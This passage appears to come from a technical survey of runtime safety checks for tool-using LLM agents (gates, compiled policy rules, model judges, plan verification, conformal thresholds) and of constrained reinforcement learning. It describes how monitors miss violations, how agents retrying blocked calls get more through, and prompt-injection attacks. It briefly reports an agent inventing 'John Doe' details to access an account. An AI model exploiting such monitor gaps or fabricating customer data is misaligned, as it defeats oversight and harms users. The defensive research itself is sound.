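The transfer total changes only when a transfer goes through, so the transfer check can calculate the new total by adding the requested amount to the current one. Unlike the car's check, it doesn't require a model of how the world moves. If no total is above 500 now, refusing every later call will keep every total within the limit. The safe set is therefore the set of ledgers in which no total exceeds 500.

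Tool calls are harder to check in other ways. The car's check could compare a handful of accelerations, but an agent's email or shell command can contain any text. Nobody can list all the safe calls in advance, so the check has to test properties of the call, such as an email's recipient. Several tools may also have the same effect, so a rule that covers only the file-deletion tool will miss a shell command that deletes the same file.

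A tool call doesn't always contain the information needed to judge it. Hossain and colleagues tested their system on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. The requests in a pair often use the same tools and differ mainly in intent, and the system did no better than its rules alone. In other cases, the danger lies in a combination of calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive local data and then connects to the network. Either action may be acceptable by itself, so the check needs a record of the earlier one.

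Many tool calls are also irreversible. The car's check can correct the car's course every half second, but a harness can't recall a sent email or reverse a completed bank transfer, so it's important to check calls before the tool runs and to concentrate on those that change something.

When a check blocks a tool call, the fallback is usually to do nothing, which is much easier to provide than a controller that can always stop a car. But doing nothing isn't always acceptable. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent guides a customer through fixing a phone, and its main failure is giving up too early. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks both changes to the database and attempts to hand the customer to a human. If required troubleshooting steps remain when the agent attempts a handoff, the system sends it back once with a list of them. With both checks, the share of tasks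 solved in all three attempts rose for all eight models tested, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored highest without the checks, rose from 74.6 to 82.5 percent.

### Rules written by hand

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For the transfer limit, the trigger would be a call to the payment tool, the condition a total above 500, and the response blocking the call. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentSpec with four models on 50 airline tasks. AgentSpec reduced violations for every model, from 29 to 8 for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 28 to 21 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose for three models but fell from 30 to 26 percent for Haiku.

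Reddy and colleagues wrote their rules as short Python functions, which they call *gates*. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, another blocks changes to the number of passengers, a third checks baggage charges, and the last requires the agent to read a record before changing it. Each gate reads the proposed call and the database, and either allows the call or returns a reason for rejecting it.

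They ran all 50 airline tasks five times with GPT-4o mini, with and without the gates. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26 percent of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8 percent. A check can raise the success rate on this benchmark because success depends on the final state of the database, and a forbidden change usually makes that state wrong. Blocking the change gives the agent another chance to complete the task correctly.

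The improvement came mostly from the tasks on which a gate blocked a call. Success rose by 19.2 points on those 26 tasks and by 5 points on the other 24, where the difference could be due to chance. Gates brought no improvement on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes, and a programming error in one gate blocked some corrected calls.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, so 95 percent of its blocks were false. Both gates enforced their rules consistently because they ran the same code every time, but that did not make the baggage rule correct.

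Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same set of tasks throughout, so the results may not carry over to new tasks, and the repeat runs don't address this weakness. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they ran that experiment only once, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the increase is only 0.4 points.

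### Rules compiled from a policy document

Writing and maintaining rules takes an engineer's time, and most organisations already have their policies in prose. Yu and colleagues built a compiler, NOMOS, that turns a written policy into rules. A language model reads each clause and proposes a rule, choosing its condition from a fixed list prepared by people. Ordinary code then checks whether the rule can work with the available tools. The model reads the document five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the readings. Checking a tool call against the finished rules doesn't require a language model.

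The checking step matters because many of the proposed rules were unusable. One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. The code repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed airline rules and 13 percent of the retail ones. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the tests in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't function.

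A rule can also be workable and still contradict the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations, which showed that the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

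They measured the effect of the finished rules with a separate, hand-written set, so that the system wasn't judged by its own rules. The check reduced the share of the agent's changes to the airline database that broke at least one hand-written rule from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. The retail figure fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. If the policy is read as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes, the reductions are smaller, from 36.8 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 13.6 to 5.3 percent for retail.

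The agent also made fewer changes to the airline database, 116 compared with 353, because the check refused 226 attempts. Yet the share of tasks it completed without breaking a rule rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent, so it did more useful work with fewer changes.

A compiled rule for the airline policy blocked an action that the policy allows. Customers can't modify basic-economy flights, but they can upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights, and the rule blocked both. Yu and colleagues found four clear false blocks of this kind in a sample of refusals. Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets would not have revealed it.

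Checks can reduce performance on ordinary tasks much more when those tasks look like attacks. AgentDojo is a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a document or message. On its banking tasks, the rules reduced successful attacks from 46.5 percent to none, but performance on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. One banking rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the check let through an injected payment to someone the user had paid before.

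On the tasks set in Slack, a workplace messaging service, attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs before the compiler repaired a rule that never fired. After the repair, no attacks succeeded, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. The repaired rule forbids sending anything to a recipient the user didn't name, and many legitimate tasks require the agent to find a recipient by reading messages. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote the policies themselves, knowing what the attacks were.

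Other systems use a language model to interpret the situation to which the rules apply. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts the rules, and a mathematical solver searches for cases in which they would break a stated security requirement. People approve the final set before deployment. During a task, ordinary code applies the rules, but a model may have to supply some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets a fact wrong, a correct rule can lead to the wrong decision.

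### Asking a model to judge

A designer can also give the proposed call, the policy and the conversation to a second language model and ask whether the call is allowed. This requires little preparation and can cover questions that are hard to express in code, such as whether the customer asked for a change. But each check takes time and money, and the second model can make mistakes.

Yu and colleagues compared a judge of this kind with their compiled rules and a hand-written set on the airline tasks:

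| Check | Preparation | Model calls for checking, in 250 runs | Success rate | Success in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| 16 hand-written rules | an engineer's time | 0 | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| 10 compiled rules | 40 model calls | 0 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Model as judge | a compiled checklist | 347 | 47.2% | 38.0% |

The differences between the judge and the compiled rules could be due to chance, but the rules were clearly faster. They took about 3 microseconds per decision, while the judge lengthened the average conversation by 74 percent, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. When Yu and colleagues replaced the judge with a model running on their own hardware, the rate of success in all five attempts fell to 16 percent.

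Judges also make mistakes that simple code wouldn't. To test their measurements, Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 database changes. It disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77 of them, and the records showed that it was wrong in 30 of those 77. In four of the 30, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for a 24-hour cancellation rule. The rules were clearly wrong in three of the 77, and nearly all the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy.

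How a system gathers facts may matter more than how it decides. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same structured facts to a set of logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model. All three classified all 20 test situations correctly. Twenty cases are too few to show that they are equally reliable, but the language model did well when it didn't have to extract the facts from a long conversation.

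In *Think Before You Act*, code checks dates, amounts and anything else in the tool records, while a model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The system treats an answer as "no" only if the model puts the probability of "yes" at 5 percent or less. The system increased the share of airline tasks solved in all three attempts for four of six agents and reduced it for two. After sending a proposed change back twice, it runs the next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops, but an agent that keeps trying can get a forbidden call through.

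### What happens after a block

Blocking a call prevents one bad action, but the agent still has to find a good one. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same check repeatedly blocked the agent, and the agent failed all five attempts.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied this problem in 2,970 runs of airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the model's calls ran immediately. In the other two, the same model also wrote a plan and judged each proposed action before it ran. The judge's instructions included the policy's safety rules in only one of these two arrangements. A rejected proposal went back for revision, but after three rejections in a row, the last proposal ran anyway.

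The judge caught up to 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules, according to the abstract and the results, though the introduction gives this as a share of runs. Yet the agents rarely completed a task without a violation. With the safety rules, GPT-OSS-20B completed 23.3 percent of the airline tasks, but none safely. GLM-4-9B completed 25.3 percent, and 4.7 percent safely.

Sah and colleagues conclude that the judge is good at finding violations but the agents are bad at recovering from them. Their figures suggest that the judge also missed many violations. In the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B with the safety rules completed the task but broke the policy in about 21 percent of its 345 runs, or roughly 72. The limit of three rejections can't explain most of these, because it was reached in only 28 runs in the whole study. In the others, the judge must have approved the violation. Many violations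 involved invented customer details. In one run without a judge, a customer didn't want to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. A judge that checks only whether the agent has identified the customer could easily accept that.

These models usually failed to recover after the judge rejected something, but they also failed most tasks when it had not intervened. When the judge had rejected something and no tool had reported an error, 18.7 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 21.3 percent of runs with neither problem. When there was both a rejection and a tool error, 7.7 percent succeeded.

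The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The arrangements with a judge used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes, as the simplest arrangement. Some of the extra tokens went to planning, so the increase from judging alone is smaller.

### Checking a plan first

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, tries to avoid dead ends by checking a whole plan before the agent calls any tools. A language model writes the plan as a flowchart of tool calls and the conditions for moving from one to the next. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the flowchart obeys the policy and that the agent can't get stuck. For example, a plan might look up a reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and then cancel it. If the policy also requires the agent to check that none of the booked flights has been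 flown, Dafny rejects the plan and the model has to revise it.

The proof depends on a description of what each tool requires and what it will return, which is the closest thing these systems have to the car's model of motion. The agent can still depart from the plan, so a separate check examines every call before it runs. If the check blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan to see what to do instead.

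Planning ahead can also handle duties that blocking calls can't enforce. Some of He and colleagues' tasks require the agent to read a file back after writing it. A check can refuse a bad write, but refusing calls can't make the agent do the later read. Soteria verifies that the plan includes the read and checks for unfinished duties at the end of the task.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and compared it with no check, a model judge and two rule-based systems, including AgentSpec. On average, it completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. The results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, show where the advantage lay:

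| Tasks | Completed, no check | Completed without a violation, no check | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, no check | Cost per task with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria improved even the plain completion rate. On the file and document tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a check, but it broke no rules in the tasks it completed. Soteria cost more in the conversational tasks because it had to make a new plan each time the customer replied.

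Soteria recorded no violations with any model, but this is to be expected because it blocks any call that would break its written specifications, and the same specifications define what counts as a violation. A mistake in them could therefore go unnoticed in both the check and the evaluation. He et al. corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results, which made the specifications more accurate but also means they weren't final before the test.

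He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 44 percent of tasks without a violation when its plan was unverified. Verifying the plan raised this to 46 percent, and letting the model build its plans from ready-made, verified pieces raised it to 50 percent, but there were still 12 violations. Checking each call as it was made, which provided the guarantee, removed all 12 and raised the rate to 60 percent.

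## Which rules a runtime check can enforce

A runtime check that can only block calls can't enforce a duty, such as reading a file back after writing it. Computer scientists established this limit for ordinary programs before language-model agents existed. Their results also apply to tool calls, with the added difficulty that a harness often can't undo a call's effects.

### Safety properties

A run can be modeled as a sequence of actions that may go on forever, and a rule as the set P of sequences it permits. The rule is a *safety property* if every sequence outside P begins with a *bad prefix*, a finite series of actions that has no continuation in P. Under the daily limit on transfers, the call that takes a recipient's total from 450 to 550 completes a bad prefix, because nothing the agent does later can undo the breach.

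The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" has no bad prefixes, meaning that no finite record can prove a violation. Even after a payment and a thousand unrelated calls, the next call could be the confirmation. A rule is a *liveness property* if every finite sequence can be continued to satisfy it. Many rules combine safety and liveness, such as "confirm every payment, and never pay more than 500".

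A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Suppose that one of the ten tool calls after each payment must be a confirmation. If none of the first nine is a confirmation, a runtime check can block any tenth call that isn't one. The check still can't guarantee a confirmation, because the agent may stop before making a tenth call.

Some rules can't be judged from a single run. One example is a rule that an agent's messages must reveal nothing about a confidential file. Whether a message reveals something depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, but a runtime check can examine only what the agent did write. A designer can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the file", which is a safety property but also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

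### Stopping a program or holding its actions back

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor evaluates each run separately from other runs. It has no information about future steps, so it can't allow a forbidden beginning on the grounds that later steps might fix it. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. Schneider proves that any rule enforced under these conditions must be a safety property.

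A monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation is detectable as soon as the time runs out, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. The monitor also needs protection from the program it checks. If an agent could edit the ledger of past transfers, it could evade the transfer check.

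Five years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor with more options can enforce more rules. They judge monitors by two standards. A monitor is *sound* if the sequence it executes always obeys the rule, and *transparent* if it leaves every compliant sequence unaltered. Each standard is easy to meet alone, since blocking everything is sound for most rules and allowing everything is transparent.

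In physical systems, a runtime check often cannot both prevent every violation and leave every compliant sequence unchanged. The water-tank shield has to plan for the worst possible flow, so it alters some sequences that would have complied. Alshiekh and colleagues hold it to a weaker standard, minimum interference, which lets it block an action whenever a violation could follow. A check on tool calls can meet both requirements for rules about the calls themselves, because it can refuse any action in the sequence.

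Ligatti and colleagues' stronger monitors, called *edit automata*, can suppress an action and insert it later. To enforce the payment rule, such a monitor holds the payment back and returns a success message to the program. When the program sends the confirmation, the monitor releases the payment and then the confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, the payment is never made. The monitor is sound because it releases only confirmed payments, and transparent because it eventually releases all of a compliant program's actions in their original order.

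This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*, under which an infinite sequence is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid beginnings. A compliant program therefore keeps reaching points where the monitor can release everything it has held. The payment rule qualifies if one confirmation covers all earlier payments, but it may not if each payment needs its own. A program could make payments 1 and 2, confirm 1, make payment 3, confirm 2, and continue forever. It confirms every payment, but one is always outstanding, so a monitor that preserves the order of actions can never release any of them. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point with a rule that programs must eventually close every resource they open.

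To hold an action back, the monitor must also simulate the action's result. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Tool calls often have this problem. For example, an agent can't write a payment confirmation that quotes the bank's reference number until the payment has gone through, because the bank issues the number with the payment.

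### Calls that can't be undone

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint, asks what remains enforceable when a check has to decide on each call before it takes effect and can't reverse it afterwards. The main theorem assumes that the check has correct answers to any factual questions in the rule. A sound and transparent check then exists if and only if the rule is a safety property and a program can decide whether any given finite sequence contains a bad prefix. (The rule must also permit at least one sequence.)

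One direction of the proof constructs a check that records executed calls and blocks a proposed call exactly when it would complete a bad prefix. Every violation of a safety property contains a bad prefix, and the executed sequence never does, so the check is sound. A compliant sequence has no bad prefix, so the check never alters it.

For the other direction, suppose a check is sound and transparent but its rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden sequence whose every beginning could still be continued in a compliant way. Suppose an agent proposes this sequence one call at a time. At every step, the calls so far are also the beginning of some compliant sequence, where transparency requires the check to allow them. The check's decision depends only on those calls, so it must allow them here too. It therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, which contradicts soundness.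 Running the check on any finite sequence also shows whether that sequence is still acceptable, because the check intervenes exactly when a bad prefix appears.

Ray's written version of this second argument has a gap. The paper defines a sound check as one that never executes a bad prefix, but the forbidden sequence in the argument has no bad prefix. The proof works if soundness means that the whole executed sequence obeys the rule, which is how Ligatti and colleagues define it.

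Two short runs show why the payment rule is hard to enforce. The agent pays in both, but confirms afterward only in the first. The two histories are identical when the agent proposes the payment, so the check must treat them alike. If it allows the payment, the second run breaks the rule and nobody can recall the money. If it blocks the payment, it stops a legitimate one in the first run. Replacing the call doesn't help, because a different action would alter the compliant run and an equivalent payment would bring back the same problem. Ray proves more generally that letting a check substitute actions doesn't enlarge the class of rules it can enforce, although a good substitute may be less disruptive than a block.

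Designers can often restate such a rule as a condition on what has already happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of requiring approval for an object before any irreversible action on it. A check can enforce this by looking for the approval in its record. Another option is to replace separate payment and confirmation tools with one that does both in a single operation, so the agent can't do one without the other.

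Even a rule about the past can be enforced only with information available when the check runs. For example, a rule against retrieving any document that contains a password can't be applied exactly before retrieval if the document's contents are still unknown. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) therefore allows rules to refer only to the results of earlier calls, and proves that under this restriction every run complies unless it ends in an error.

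A duty to do something later is easier to check in a plan, as in Soteria. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a security agent that must close every incident ticket it opens. The software converts the agent's plan into a diagram of states and transitions, and a model checker tests whether every path that opens a ticket also closes it. If a path doesn't, the agent receives it as feedback for revising the plan. The diagram allows each loop to repeat any number of times, so the checker may reject safe plans. A ticket may also stay open under an accepted plan, because the ticket service could fail or a runtime check could block a later call.

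It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a rule does anything. Yu and colleagues' Slack rule never fired until they repaired it. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a rule will ever block anything if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down. A program can always determine this for a more limited language in which counters only go up, and that language can still express spending caps, quotas and bans on sending after a user revokes access.

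### Rules that need judgement

The theorem's assumption of correct answers is reasonable for the transfer limit, because the check can add up the ledger. It is much less reasonable for "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient". A program can look up the recipient, but someone or something has to judge whether the text contains personal data. The rule is still a safety property, since the email that breaks it completes a bad prefix, but the check may not recognise the violation.

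Such a check typically uses a classifier or language model to assign each call a danger score and blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold, so it can miss violations and block compliant calls. The miss rate is the share of violations that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant calls that the check blocks.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 1 percent break the rule, and the check has a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-block rate of 2 percent:

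| Proposals | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Compliant | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,707 | 293 | 10,000 |

Five violations get through. Of the 293 blocked calls, 198, or about two-thirds, are compliant. The check correctly allows 98 percent of compliant calls, but there are 99 times as many compliant calls as violations, so false blocks outnumber correct ones. If only 0.1 percent of proposed calls were violations, about 95 percent of the blocks would be false. A person reviewing the blocked calls would mostly see mistakes and might start approving everything.

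False blocks also accumulate within a task. If the errors are independent, an agent that makes 20 compliant calls has a 33 percent chance of at least one false block.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the scores of compliant and violating calls follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the error rates above. Lowering the threshold until the check misses only 1 percent of violations would raise the false-block rate to about 8.5 percent. The check would then allow one violation instead of five, but block about 840 compliant calls instead of 198.

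The information available to a runtime check limits how low its false-block rate can be for a given miss rate. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to derive this limit. The best check ranks calls by how much more likely the available evidence would be if the call were a violation than if it were compliant. Extra information may lower the limit.

Ray tested whether context helps a judge recognise unauthorised tool calls, using 123 calls from AgentDojo. Each call appeared in two versions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can't distinguish them. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher danger score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. A judge may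 therefore have the right information and still be unable to use it. However, in a separate test of 23 judges on 132 AgentDojo instructions, larger models weren't consistently better at separating violations from compliant requests.

### When blocking changes the next proposal

The 10,000-proposal example assumes that the agent would make the same proposals whatever the check did. That is realistic for a log of past calls, but a live agent usually learns that a call was blocked and may try something else. Suppose it rewords each blocked violation and makes up to three attempts, and the check misses each attempt independently with a probability of 5 percent. About 14 of the 100 violations would then get through, compared with five if the agent gave up after a block, even though the check is equally accurate in both cases.

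Ray proves that records of unchecked runs can't distinguish such cases. Imagine two agents, A and B, that each make two proposals. Without a check, they behave identically, sometimes breaking the rule with the first proposal but never with the second. If a check blocks the first proposal, A's next proposal always complies, but B's sometimes breaks the rule. Any method that uses only unchecked runs and the judge's scores on them receives the same data for both agents, so it must give the same answer for both. But B needs more blocking to eliminate violations. To find out which agent they have, developers need to run it with the check in place.

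Ray also compared runs with and without a check, using a small agent on AgentDojo tasks that contained attacks. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. The check did this by blocking 78 percent of all tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without the check, but the check still blocked 85 percent of calls, and task success fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent.

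In a further experiment, Ray matched 389 runs by task and attack. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the check, and 5 succeeded only with it. For a 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the check as proof that blocking can cause new failures. That is plausible, but the agent's behaviour also varied between repeats. Without any check, 45 attacks succeeded on these tasks in the original experiment and 38 in the repeat. Some of the 5 and the 22 could therefore be due to chance, and estimating how many would require repeated runs without a check.

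### What a calibrated threshold promises

Designers can set the threshold from data. In *conformal calibration*, they collect known violations, have the judge score each one, and choose a threshold that would miss only a few of them. With 99 violations and a target miss rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new violation comes from the same source as the 99, and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The check misses it if its score is one of the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is 5 percent. This holds for any judge, even a poor one.

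In general, with n violations and a target δ, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)δ, rounded down. If the result is zero, no score is low enough to be the threshold, and the check has to block everything. A 5 percent target therefore needs at least 19 known violations. Ray's test set had only 35, and splitting it for calibration and testing left 17 or 18 in each half, so all 23 judges blocked everything at that target.

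The certificate limits missed violations but not false blocks, so a check that blocks everything meets the target. With a 10 percent target, one of Ray's judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of compliant requests. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a related limit for models that extract information from documents. If a model's error rate is above the target, no method applied afterwards can reach the target without withholding many of the model's answers.

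The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over all the sets of violations the designer might have collected. In the example with 99 violations, about one set in ten would produce a threshold that misses more than 8 percent of future violations. The certificate would still be valid, because other sets produce thresholds that miss fewer than 5 percent.

If a check has a 5 percent chance of missing each violation, its chance of missing at least one during a task can be higher. To keep the chance per task at 5 percent when a task has up to ten calls, Ray's simplest method divides the target by ten, to 0.5 percent per call, which requires at least 199 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, but future tasks must resemble the ones used for calibration.

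An average can also hide a serious failure in one part of a tool call. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, point out that untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never determine its recipient. On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, they tested a check with a single limit of 10 percent on the share of all fields that were both corrupted and allowed. The actual share was only 2.9 percent, yet the check allowed every attacked field that determined where an action would go. These fields are such a small part of the total that allowing all the attacked ones still kept the average under the limit.

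Rahman and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1 percent limit on violations in destination fields, the measured rate was between 0 and 0.3 percent across six models, but their measure of remaining usefulness was only 9.4 to 14.9 percent. The danger score in that comparison was also computed using the attacker's text, which a real check wouldn't have. With at most 22 calibration examples, passwords and other credentials were too rare to certify separately. Even for the model with the most favourable data, the lowest certifiable limit averaged 6.7 percent.

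All these guarantees require future violations to resemble the calibration examples, a condition called *exchangeability*. Blocking can undermine this condition, because an agent's second attempt after a refusal may look quite different from its first. A designer can collect new violations with the check running and recalibrate, but the new threshold may change the agent's behaviour again. Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only if exchangeability holds or they have recalibrated under the new conditions. When they carry a threshold over unchanged, they report only how often the check stayed within its limit.

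## How constraints are built in during training

A calibrated check limits how many of a policy's violations get through, but the policy may keep proposing them. A training constraint is meant to make the policy propose fewer violations by changing its parameters, θ. The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Many training methods for robots, and some for language models, are ways of solving it.

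### Reward, cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary kind: a cost function *c*, which scores each step for breaking the rule, and a limit *d*. For a crash, *c* might be 1, and 0 for everything else. The expected return is written J_R, and the expected total cost has the same form:

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

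A designer with several rules can give each its own cost and limit. Unlike with a penalty, nobody has to decide how much energy or money a crash is worth, only how many crashes are acceptable. Luo and colleagues had found it very hard to get such a value for their cooling plants. But the discount factor applies to costs as well as rewards, so with γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts for only 0.37 times as much as a crash at the start.

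Suppose a delivery van can take a mountain road or a valley road. The mountain road earns 10 per trip, but the van crashes on 2 percent of trips. The valley road earns 6 and never leads to a crash. A trip earns its full reward even if the van crashes, because the crash counts separately as a cost of 1. If the policy takes the mountain road with probability p, then

J_R = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_C = 0.02p

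With a limit of 1 percent, p can be at most one half. The best policy tosses a coin before each trip and earns 8 on average. It meets its constraint exactly and crashes an average of 1,000 times in 100,000 trips.

The limit applies to an average, so it does not rule out a crash on any particular trip. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object for this reason to using the framework where failures are catastrophic. They treat the requirement that failure never happen as the limiting case in which *d* is zero. Costs can't be negative, so an average cost of zero means the probability of a crash is also zero.

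### Turning the limit into a price

Most algorithms for these problems use the *Lagrangian*, which combines the reward, the cost and the limit in one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For each policy, we can choose λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. The policy that maximizes this minimum is therefore the one with the highest J_R among those within the limit.

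Algorithms reverse the order by fixing λ, finding a good policy for it, and then adjusting λ. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on the problem as an ordinary one in which the reward at each step is r − λc.

Reversing the order gives the same optimal value if at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, a requirement called Slater's condition. The valley road satisfies it because its cost is zero and the limit is 0.01. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the two values are equal for a general class of policies, and approximately equal for sufficiently flexible neural networks.

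For the van, the Lagrangian is

L = 6 + 0.01λ + p(4 − 0.02λ)

The best p is 1 when λ is below 200, because the last bracket is positive, and 0 when λ is above 200. The best achievable L is therefore 10 − 0.01λ below 200 and 6 + 0.01λ above it. It is lowest at λ = 200, where both expressions equal 8. With a penalty of 200 per crash, the mountain road's expected penalty of 4 exactly cancels its extra reward.

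### Alternating updates

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it along with the policy. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which applies the method to teams of agents, gives the usual template of two alternating updates:

θ ← θ + η_θ × (gradient of L with respect to θ)

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d))

The learning rates η_θ and η_λ set the size of the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". λ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. In practice, one neural network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average in that state. It then makes the action more probable if the extra reward exceeds λ times the extra cost.

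Suppose the van's learning rate η_λ is 3,000 and the algorithm finds the best policy for each λ before changing λ. λ starts at 0 and the van takes the mountain road. The cost exceeds the limit by 0.01, so λ rises by 30 a round. After seven rounds λ reaches 210 and the van switches to the valley road. The cost is now 0.01 below the limit, so λ falls back to 180 and the van returns to the mountain road. From then on, it alternates between the two roads. If each round is 1,000 trips, the van will crash about 140 times on average before it first tries the valley road.

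Averaged over the rounds of training, the van takes each road on half its trips, which is the right answer, but no single round's policy splits the trips this way. An engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one that either crashes on 2 percent of trips or never uses the mountain road. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general weakness. In their example, a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. The best policy chooses at random between its options, and no fixed weighting of the three goals makes a learner settle on it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Lagrangian and the constrained problem equivalent under Slater's condition. Under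 that condition, the two have the same best achievable value, 8 in the van's case, but solving the Lagrangian may not produce the policy that achieves it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this problem by making λ an input to the policy and continuing to update it after deployment. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one. The van would keep switching between the roads based on its recent crashes, so the method relies on some crashes happening.

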